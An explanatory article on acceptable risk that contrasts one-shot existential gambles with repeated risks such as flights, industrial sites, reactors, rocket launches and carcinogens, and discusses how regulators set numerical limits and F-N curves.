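# Acceptable risk for a single irreversible gamble and for repeated risks

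## What makes a risk one-shot rather than repeated?

Acceptable risk is the level of danger that a person, company or public authority will tolerate for some benefit. Most rules about it developed around activities that people repeat, such as flying, factory work and running nuclear reactors. Accidents in these activities leave a record, and regulators can tighten the rules when the record is bad. A smaller literature deals with dangers that people would face only once and could not recover from.

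The difference between one-shot and repeated risks matters even when the probabilities are equal. An airline passenger might face a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on a flight, and a laboratory experiment might have the same chance of ending humanity. Few travellers would cancel a trip over such odds, but it is far from obvious that the laboratory should accept them.

Both numbers have real counterparts, though only the one for flights is based on counted losses. IATA (2026), the global airline trade association, put the fatality risk of commercial flights at 0.12 per million over 2021–2025, or about 1 in 8 million. A crash that kills half the people aboard counts as half a loss in this measure. The figure for 2025 alone was 0.17, because a few crashes can move it even in a year with 38.7 million flights. The number for the experiment comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal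 scholar, who wrote about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator that opened on Long Island in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions could produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Hemel reported in *The End of the World As We Know It?* that Posner assumed a risk of 1 in 10 million for the sake of argument, a guess that fell between two published calculations of the upper limit. The Harvard physicists whom Hemel asked put the true risk at zero or as good as zero.

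### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word "risk". An engineer who puts the risk of a leak at 1 in 1,000 means its probability. An analyst who compares the risks of nuclear power and fossil fuels usually means the probability of an accident multiplied by a measure of its harm, often the number of deaths. This second meaning entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some analysts now accept only this meaning. In numerical safety limits, "risk" mostly means the probability alone.

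A risk criterion is a stated rule for deciding whether someone may take a risk. It usually sets a maximum probability per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour, a launch, a year or a lifetime. For example, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) reports that Britain's radiation protection board required the risk of serious harm to health from a nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year. The choice of unit can change how safe an activity looks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who found one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022. Other analysts count deaths per billion passenger miles or fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Barnett prefers boardings because that is the risk a person holding a boarding pass would ask about. Since many accidents happen around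 take-off and landing, a count per mile makes long journeys look safer than a count per boarding does.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300,000 × 1/1,000, or $300. No owner will lose $300, because each will lose either nothing or the whole house. But an insurer with 100,000 such policies can count on about 100 fires and a bill of about $30 million, which is $300 per policy.

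An owner who pays $400 for this insurance loses $100 a year on average but may still be choosing well, because buying it can have the higher expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, except that each outcome is measured by how good or bad it is for the chooser. The house costs 750 times as much as the premium, but if losing it would be more than 1,000 times as bad for the owner as paying the premium, the policy is worth buying. Economists call it risk aversion when someone prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value, and Kent uses insurance as an everyday example. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, all the major variants of technological risk analysis rest on expected utility, with probabilities understood as frequencies or propensities in the world rather than just as degrees of belief. Analysts have such frequencies for flights,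 but they may have only degrees of belief about a catastrophe without precedent.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors permanently at subsistence level, or a totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the world, and either could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves also notes that extinction has to be premature to count, since the heat death of the universe makes it inevitable eventually.

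### Four features that come apart

People call a risk one-shot for at least four reasons: the chooser faces the choice only once, a loss would leave whoever gambled with no further choices, the danger reaches everyone together, and nobody has a record of past trials. The collider, as its critics described it, came close to having all four features. Most risks have only some of them, so an argument that depends on one feature may fail for a risk that has only the others.

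Whether a risk is one-shot or repeated depends on whose risk it is. A patient can have their appendix removed only once, and death during the operation would be irreversible. For the hospital, the operation is one of hundreds that year, and the surgeon can quote a death rate from earlier patients. Similarly, a laboratory may run only one dangerous experiment in its history, while humanity lives through dozens at different laboratories over the same years.

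A loss can be terminal for one party but not for others. The dodo died out in the seventeenth century, but the sailors and settlers on Mauritius went on making choices. Human extinction would leave nobody to make them. It can be hard to tell whether a catastrophe short of extinction is terminal. Greaves observes that someone living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, however likely that seemed.

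Common exposure means that many people face the same hazard together, rather than each facing a separate one. If ten million passengers each run a 1 in 10 million risk on separate flights, one of them dies on average. If the same ten million people instead share a single hazard with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is still one, but either everyone dies or, far more likely, nobody does. A danger can also reach everyone without being terminal. A solar storm that knocked out power grids around the world would affect nearly all of humanity, but people could still build sturdier grids afterward.

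Whether a risk is one-shot doesn't depend on whether there is a record of similar events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a component whose failure rate engineers know from long, documented use with a new type of component, for which they have only experts' estimates. The new component has no record, but a failure on the test bench would destroy at most the component. A large enough asteroid impact could kill everyone, and humanity has never been through one, but craters on the Earth and the Moon provide a record of earlier impacts. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, points out that of the four dangers Posner examined (asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism), only asteroids allow an objective estimate of the probabilities.

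Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, criticises the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. On the traditional view of probability, such a figure must be based on a collection of repeated events, and extinction leaves "no room for repeats". Stern grants that asteroids are an exception, because impacts have happened many times on Earth or the Moon. Even with this record, estimates differ widely. Stern cites a calculation from lunar impacts that puts the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Ord puts the chance of extinction by asteroid at 1 in 1 million. Where there is no record, a probability can only express how strongly someone expects the event, and Stern would use such figures to rank dangers, not to measure them.

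### How risk adds up over many trials

Suppose that each trial carries a probability *p* of some loss and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* of them is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one loss is whatever remains:

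1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives the example of New Orleans, which flooded in 2005. The Corps of Engineers had estimated the probability of such a flood at 0.33% a year. The chance of avoiding one for thirty years is 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.906, so the cumulative risk is 9.4%, which Posner rounds to almost 10%. Multiplying 0.33% by thirty gives 9.9%. This shortcut is close when the total is small, but over 300 years it gives 99% instead of the correct 63%.

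By the same formula, if each of the 38.7 million flights in 2025 had carried a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash with no survivors, the chance of at least one such crash that year would have been 98%. Air travel would continue after such a crash, but if as many experiments each carried the same chance of ending humanity, there would be a 98% chance that humanity would not survive them.

Physicists have published mistakes in this arithmetic. Before the RHIC collider started up, Dar and colleagues at CERN calculated that the chance of a fast strangelet disaster over its planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. This figure was an upper bound on the probability, not an estimate of it. The team concluded that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that the bound doesn't support this conclusion. Five hundred million years is 50 million runs of ten years each,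 and if the risk were 1 in 50 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be 63%. Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero, but the bound alone cannot establish that.

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it is false, the calculated risk can be too low or too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these chances gives a 1 in a billion chance that all three fail together, but a single fire or a repeated maintenance error could disable them all. A shared cause can also make a cumulative risk smaller than the formula implies. For example, physicists might see a 1 in 10 million chance that an unknown law of nature would make the very first run of a collider destroy the Earth. If the first run passes without incident, there is no such law,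 and a thousand more runs add nothing to the danger. The total risk is therefore 1 in 10 million, whereas a thousand independent chances of that size would add up to about 1 in 10,000.

### Yearly rates and one-time chances

A yearly rate describes an ongoing danger whose total risk grows for as long as people stay exposed, while a one-time chance applies to a single event and stops adding risk once the event is over. The historical comparisons that Freitas-Groff collected in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for the danger from superhuman artificial intelligence include both kinds. Extinction by asteroid is naturally expressed as a chance per year, but the chance that a given asteroid strike or invention causes extinction is a chance per event. Freitas-Groff kept separate estimates for the risk per event, over ten years and over fifty, and warned that the total for an event will typically be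 higher than the annual figure.

A one-time risk can be compared with an annual risk only over a stated period, though writers often treat them as the same kind of number. Kent reports an estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across. Over a single year, an experiment with a one-time risk of 1 in 10 million is ten times as dangerous as the asteroid. Over a century, the asteroid risk adds up to about 1 in 1 million, so the experiment is a tenth as dangerous if nobody repeats it.

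An existential catastrophe is final, but humanity can be exposed to the risk of one for as long as it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that existential risks are "repeated risks", which humanity faces in every period of its existence, and that Bostrom's reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall to around two in a million. Many of the writers Thorstad discusses put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. Bostrom's reduction is therefore enormous when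 stated per century, and much of it concerns centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

Writers can easily lose the time period attached to a risk estimate, as happened with Posner's figure for the collider. Hemel gives it as a 1 in 10 million chance over ten years of operation, which meant 600 expected deaths with six billion people alive. Parson gives it as 1 in 10 million per year, which is ten times as much over ten years. The CERN bound has a similar problem. Parson gives it as 1 in 500 million per year, which agrees with Kent's 1 in 50 million for the ten-year run, while Hemel prints 1 in 500 million beside a ten-year figure without stating a period.

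Confusing a yearly risk with the risk for a whole decade can reverse a decision. In the cost-benefit calculation that Parson reconstructs, the collider has a net benefit of $400 million before counting the danger. If the end of the world is valued at a loss of $600 trillion, a risk of 1 in 10 million per year for ten years reduces that benefit by about $500 million, so the project should not go ahead. If 1 in 10 million is the risk for the whole decade, the reduction is at most $60 million and the collider still has a net benefit of at least $340 million.

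## How are limits set for risks taken many times?

Regulators of aircraft, factories, reactors and rockets publish numerical limits on risk. They set most of these limits by counting past deaths, then scaling the number down to suit a new machine or a new group of people. The best-known limit, a one in a million chance of cancer, began as a specification for laboratory tests on meat.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

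*System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Engineers first list the "failure conditions", the dangerous or inconvenient states that one or more faults could cause. The worse a condition's effects, the rarer it must be.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
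|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of 1 in 1 billion dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each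 an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Only the first of these fractions describes how often aircraft crashed. The second was a rough estimate, and the third was an assumption that kept the amount of paperwork manageable. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

The world's large commercial jets, excluding Russian and Chinese models, flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Across this fleet, a single failure condition right at the limit would occur 0.078 times a year, or about once in thirteen years. If every aircraft had 100 such conditions, system failures alone would cause about eight catastrophes a year. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025,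 or about three a year. Real aircraft therefore do much better than the limit requires, either because they have fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions or because most of these conditions are far rarer than 1 in a billion.

The number of accidents depends on which ones are counted. Boeing left out the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025 because investigators had not yet categorized it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), only one of the 242 people on board survived. The Foundation's own count, which also covers propeller airliners, averages 11.8 fatal accidents a year for 2020–2024, and Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report* gives eight for 2025. All these figures are far below the 78 severe accidents that 78.3 million hours would have produced at the 1960s rate.

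The FAA does not treat the numbers as goals for the accident rate, and a manufacturer cannot satisfy the agency with a calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks the failure is. Engineers must also look for events, such as a burst tyre, that could disable several supposedly independent systems at once. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below 1 in a billion does not make it acceptable. The FAA accepts results up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion, since calculations of such small probabilities are inexact.

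### The British bands and the duty between them

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sets limits for the person at risk rather than for the machine. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands by individual risk, the chance that a given person dies from the hazard in a year. HSE regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. A risk in between is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP.

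HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, traces the three bands to a 1992 document on the risks of nuclear power stations. HSE had settled on 1 in 1,000 as about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because people who live near a plant have not chosen the risk. HSE compared the lower boundary, 1 in a million, with the overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and with the risks of everyday conveniences such as gas and electricity.

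In the nuclear document, which the nuclear regulator ONR now publishes, HSE acknowledged that other industries would not all need precisely the same limits. But when it later proposed one framework for every industry, none of the more than 150 responses identified a field in which the criteria would cause difficulties. This may be partly because the upper limit is so lenient. A worker who faced the maximum risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for 45 years would have a 4.4% chance of dying from it. The average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at work is now roughly 1 in 250,000 a year, so for most companies the duty in the middle band matters more than the limit above it.

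This duty goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The Board, which ran Britain's coal mines, argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal ruled against it. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The employer must prove this, and the Board had not made the comparison for the roadway that collapsed.

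Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all ten of its workers. Each worker's risk is then 1 in 2,000 a year, which falls in the middle band. A shut-off valve would reduce the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10,000 a year and would last 25 years. Over that time, the expected number of deaths would fall by 0.1, from 0.125 to 0.025. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, so the benefit would be about £100,000, not counting injuries or damage to the plant.

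If the valve costs £250,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the gross disproportion test, the company probably has to install it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the only remedy were to rebuild the plant for £5 million, fifty times the benefit, the company could refuse. HSE has never fixed the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Its guidance points to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987. The multiples proposed there were up to 3 for workers and between 2 and 10 for the public, depending on the level of risk.

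HSE explains the £1 million as what people would pay for small improvements in safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is not a price for any particular person's life. Most people would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death, so it makes sense only for small risks to many people. In everyday enforcement, inspectors often don't need this calculation, because a company that follows recognised good practice has usually done enough. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* confirms that inspectors of major industrial hazards follow the same framework. For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE has separate criteria, which analysts often draw as F-N curves.

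### One in a million

American regulators of cancer-causing substances also use one in a million as a threshold, but they count it over a lifetime instead of a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, limits harmful discharges from factories to a level at which lifelong exposure would cause one extra death per million people, according to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*. Spread over seventy years, this limit is 1 in 70 million a year, which is seventy times stricter than the boundary of HSE's lowest band.

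The number comes from the regulation of cattle drugs. The Delaney clauses, which Congress began adding to food law in 1958, barred manufacturers from putting cancer-causing substances into food. Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) describes an exception for animal drugs: farmers could use such a drug if approved tests found no residue of it in meat, milk or eggs. One drug that needed the exception was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. But a test finds "no residue" whenever the amount is too small for it to detect, and chemists kept inventing more sensitive tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore had to decide how sensitive a test needed to be. It required a test that could detect any residue carrying more than a certain risk of cancer.

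In 1973 the FDA proposed limiting the risk of cancer to 1 in 100 million. The unsigned notes *the origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* trace this figure to a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan, who had developed a way to estimate the effects of tiny doses from animal experiments with large ones. The FDA's final rule in 1977 relaxed the limit to 1 in a million. According to another set of notes, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, the FDA considered such a risk to be "of insignificant public health concern" and pointed out that the average American had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident each year. Over seventy years, the risk from traffic would come to about 1.7%, more than 17,000 times the limit for cancer.

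The FDA's figure, a lifetime risk of one in a million, was too small to check by counting deaths. If all 220 million Americans alive in 1977 had run the full risk, about three a year would have died from it, among nearly 400,000 annual deaths from cancer. Estimates of the risk at a given dose came from animal experiments and a mathematical formula rather than from human cases. Econlib says the FDA looked for a number "essentially equivalent to zero", and compares it to a person's chance of dying in any given hour, which is also roughly one in a million.

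Other agencies later used the figure for purposes unrelated to testing meat. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, found that many authorities had adopted it as the standard for cleaning up hazardous waste. Kelly telephoned the federal officials who worked with the number, and none of them could document where it came from. This doesn't make it a bad limit, but it means few of its users could have explained why it should be 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100,000. The EPA's 1990 rules for waste sites allow a range of acceptable lifetime risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

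### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors, proposed a systematic way to find acceptable levels of risk. He assumed that through long trial and error, society had arrived at a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies. Analysts could then work out that balance from statistics and apply it to new technologies.

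Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, driving, flying and using electric power. Starr also estimated each participant's benefit in dollars, from either what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. Comparing the two suggested that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. They appeared to use the risk of death from disease, about one in a million per hour, as a yardstick for how much danger to accept.

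Critics doubted both Starr's calculation and the assumption behind it. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how an analyst handled a few uncertain figures. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked a group of people in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The participants found most of these too dangerous as they stood and did not think the riskier ones tended to bring greater benefits. This is a serious problem for Starr, because it suggests that accident statistics show what people put up with rather than what they find acceptable.

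People can also take a risk without knowing about it. Many smokers started before scientists had established that smoking causes lung cancer, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much cancer risk they were willing to run. Starr's averages also leave out who gains and who suffers, for example when a power station serves a distant city while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Finally, the method relies on a long period of trial and error, which a new technology has not yet had.

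### A thousandth of the background risk

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used existing death rates to set a limit on the risk from nuclear power plants, rather than to infer what risks people found acceptable. It decided that a plant should be allowed to add no more than one-tenth of one percent to the dangers its neighbours already faced.

The NRC applied this share to two kinds of death. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal is 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. That risk was about 1 in 500 a year, so the goal is 1 in 500,000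 a year.

A goal defined as a share of background risk changes whenever the background risk does. If safer roads halved the number of accidental deaths, the limit for reactors would become twice as strict even though the reactors had not changed. A country with more dangerous roads could likewise permit more dangerous reactors. The NRC's choice is easier to defend as a promise that a plant will not noticeably increase its neighbours' risk than as a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

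Engineers cannot easily check a design against the death rate in the surrounding area, so the NRC also uses targets for the reactor itself. Severe damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 94 or so reactors in the United States would average one such accident about every century, and the world's 440 would average one about every 23 years. Reactors worldwide have now operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the American target rate, two cores would have been damaged in that time, but at least five were: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Most of the world's reactors never had to meet the American target, and a single tsunami caused all three accidents at Fukushima. Even so, the comparison suggests that older reactors were more dangerous than the target allows.

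### Limits for each rocket launch

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, and since March 2026 it has issued every licence under a single set of rules called Part 450 (FAA, 2026). Section 450.101 limits the risk from each launch (eCFR, *Safety criteria*). The expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000, and the chance that any one member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 in a million.

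Neither limit could replace the other. A rocket that passed over a city might expose a million people to a 1 in a billion risk each. That is well within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the collective limit. A rocket that exposed only one person, in a farmhouse, to a 1 in 20,000 risk could meet the collective limit, but that person's risk would be fifty times the individual limit.

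The collective limit came from the US Air Force, which had long run the country's main launch sites. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) gives the history. The Air Force used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and explosive blast. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, it decided it could safely replace these limits with a combined limit of 100 per million. NASA adopted the same figure that year, and the FAA followed in 2016.

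The change was smaller than it looks, because three limits of 30 per million already added up to 90 per million. Rounding made more difference, because the FAA now expresses the limit to one significant figure, as 0.0001, so a launch with a calculated risk of up to 149 per million still passes. The agency justified this by pointing to the uncertainty in the calculations, which can be very large. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) describes an exercise in which several launch sites analysed the same scenario with their own software, and their estimates of expected casualties differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

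The clean safety record did not prove that the limit could be loosened. If all 5,000 launches had carried the full 90 expected casualties per million launches, the total would have been 0.45, and the chance of no casualties would have been at least 64%. The FAA made a similar point when the rocket company Orbital Sciences asked it to base a more lenient individual limit on the historical data. The agency replied that a record without casualties is what one would expect from only a few thousand American launches at a risk of one in a million per person, and that this was too little evidence to relax the rule.

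A limit per launch also allows the total risk to grow with the number of launches. Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal year 2025 and expects up to 507 a year by 2036. If each ran at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the public could expect one casualty about every 49 years at the 2025 rate and about every 20 years at the 2036 rate. The FAA has raised the possibility of a yearly risk "budget" for the entire industry, based on the industry's value to the country and on comparisons with other forms of transport. SpARC's *Recommendation Report* says that the committee of launch companies and other experts that considered this idea could not agree on it. The committee did ask the FAA to consider looser limits, arguing that the present ones are more than fifteen years old and may hold back launches from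 inland sites. FAA records show that in 2024 SpaceX requested a collective limit of 2 in 10,000 for test flights of its Starship rocket, twice the normal figure.

### What repetition provides

When an activity is repeated, regulators can set a limit against its base rate, the known frequency of past accidents. Base rates were best for aviation and factory work, where accidents were common enough to count, and much weaker for rockets. SpARC cites FAA guidance under which an operator would need 87,000 flights without a failure to show, with only 50% confidence, that its vehicle was about as reliable as ordinary civil aircraft. The FAA had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 reentries. Regulators had no usable base rate for the cancer limit.

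Repetition also spreads the benefits over many of the people who bear the risk. An airline passenger gets a journey in return for the small risk of each flight, and most passengers fly many times without ever being in a crash. A factory worker gets wages. People who live near a reactor or under the path of a rocket get less in return for the risk they bear, and regulators have partly compensated with stricter limits. HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. The FAA likewise allows people who work at neighbouring launch facilities ten times the risk it allows everyone else.

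The last advantage is that regulators can correct a mistake after an accident. Part 450 in the eCFR requires a launch operator to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any discrepancy before that vehicle flies again. The NRC adopted its safety goals seven years after the Three Mile Island accident showed that a core could melt in an American commercial reactor.

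Boeing's engineers had rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, Boeing redesigned the software, and Congress passed a law in 2020 that changed how the FAA certifies new designs. When the FAA revised its guidance in 2024, it followed one of the law's instructions and asked manufacturers to document more clearly the failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. It did not change the limit of 1 in a billion.

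## What limit follows when one hazard threatens everyone?

A limit on individual risk caps each person's chance of dying from a hazard, however many others face it. This is enough for a dangerous machine in one workshop, but not for a danger to all of humanity. Suppose a new technology had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone. HSE regards that level of individual risk as "broadly acceptable", but with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

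HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow far more. An extinction risk of that size would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year and give humanity about a 1% chance of dying out within a century.

Individual risk leaves out the number of people in danger, so large accidents need a separate limit. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that two accidents can carry the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than a hundred. Some companies try to correct for this by dividing the individual limit by the number of people exposed, so that 1 in 100,000 for one person becomes 1 in a million for ten. Stanley and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the risk one person should have to bear doesn't depend on how many others face it.

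### Limits on large accidents

Societal risk describes how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people are likely to happen. Analysts usually draw it as an F-N curve, which plots this frequency per year (F) against the number of deaths (N).

HSE has only one firm point on this graph. It regards an industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from one government's judgment about one place, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

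To judge accidents of other sizes, HSE needed a line through this point. HSE guidance for major hazard sites, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1. This means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so F multiplied by N always comes to the same number:

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

Suppose a chemical plant expects a fire that kills one worker once in 500 years, an explosion that kills ten people once in 2,000 years and a gas leak that kills a hundred once in 8,000 years. Adding up the frequencies gives three points on its F-N curve:

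| Deaths in one accident | Expected frequency per year | Limit at slope −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | about 1 in 380 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The plant meets HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, since only the gas leak could kill that many. It fails at 100 deaths, even though the leak is the rarest of the three accidents.

Extending the same line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit for human extinction:

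0.01 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year

This limit is a little more than one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²) each year, or once in 800 billion years. It is 800,000 times stricter than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable for an individual. HSE's guidance also placed a lower boundary a hundred times below the line. Between the two, at about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ per year, a company would still have to show that it had made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

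Some regulators have used a steeper line. Dutch authorities adopted a slope of −2, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare. A line with this slope through HSE's point sets the limit for 8 billion deaths at about 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year. The choice of slope changes the limit by only a factor of two for an accident with 100 deaths, but by a factor of 160 million for extinction.

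Regulators' charts usually stop at a few thousand deaths, because a chemical plant can kill only the people within reach of its fires and gas clouds. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extinction resembles the industrial hazards at Canvey Island much less than either of these does. The extended line shows what consistency with HSE's criterion would require, but nobody has ever agreed to it as a limit.

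Societal limits have also been weaker in practice than individual ones. In its guidance, HSE said its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and it asked companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

### Fair risks and catastrophes

A slope of −2 expresses catastrophe aversion, the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Many people find this view natural, but it can conflict with the equally natural idea that risks should fall evenly on everyone, as the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980).

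A small example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a planner can either let one of two people die for certain while the other stays safe, or give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and a planner who wants to share risks fairly will choose the equal chances. With equal chances, there is a 25% probability that nobody dies, a 50% probability that one person dies and a 25% probability that both die. If D(1) and D(2) stand for how bad the planner considers one death and two deaths, preferring this gamble to one certain death means that

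½ D(1) + ¼ D(2) < D(1)

This simplifies to D(2) < 2 × D(1), so the planner must regard two deaths as less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse planner regards two deaths as more than twice as bad. Keeney showed that anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and who prefers evenly spread risks, must be "risk prone" about deaths. Such a planner would prefer a 1 in 8 billion chance of human extinction to the certain death of one person.

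Most people don't seem to think this way. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a follow-up in the same journal, reports a survey asking people to compare one certain death in a population of N with independent risks of 1/N for everyone. The independent risks are fairer, but they could kill several people at once. The results suggested that a majority were averse to catastrophes, at least in this kind of choice.

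A planner can avoid the conflict by treating fairness as a separate goal. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Robert Winkler distinguished a fair distribution of risk beforehand from a fair distribution of deaths afterwards, and gave weight to both alongside the number of deaths. Extinction would be fair in both senses, at least among people alive at the time, because everyone would face the same risk and meet the same fate. Fairness therefore cannot explain why the limit on extinction risk should be stricter.

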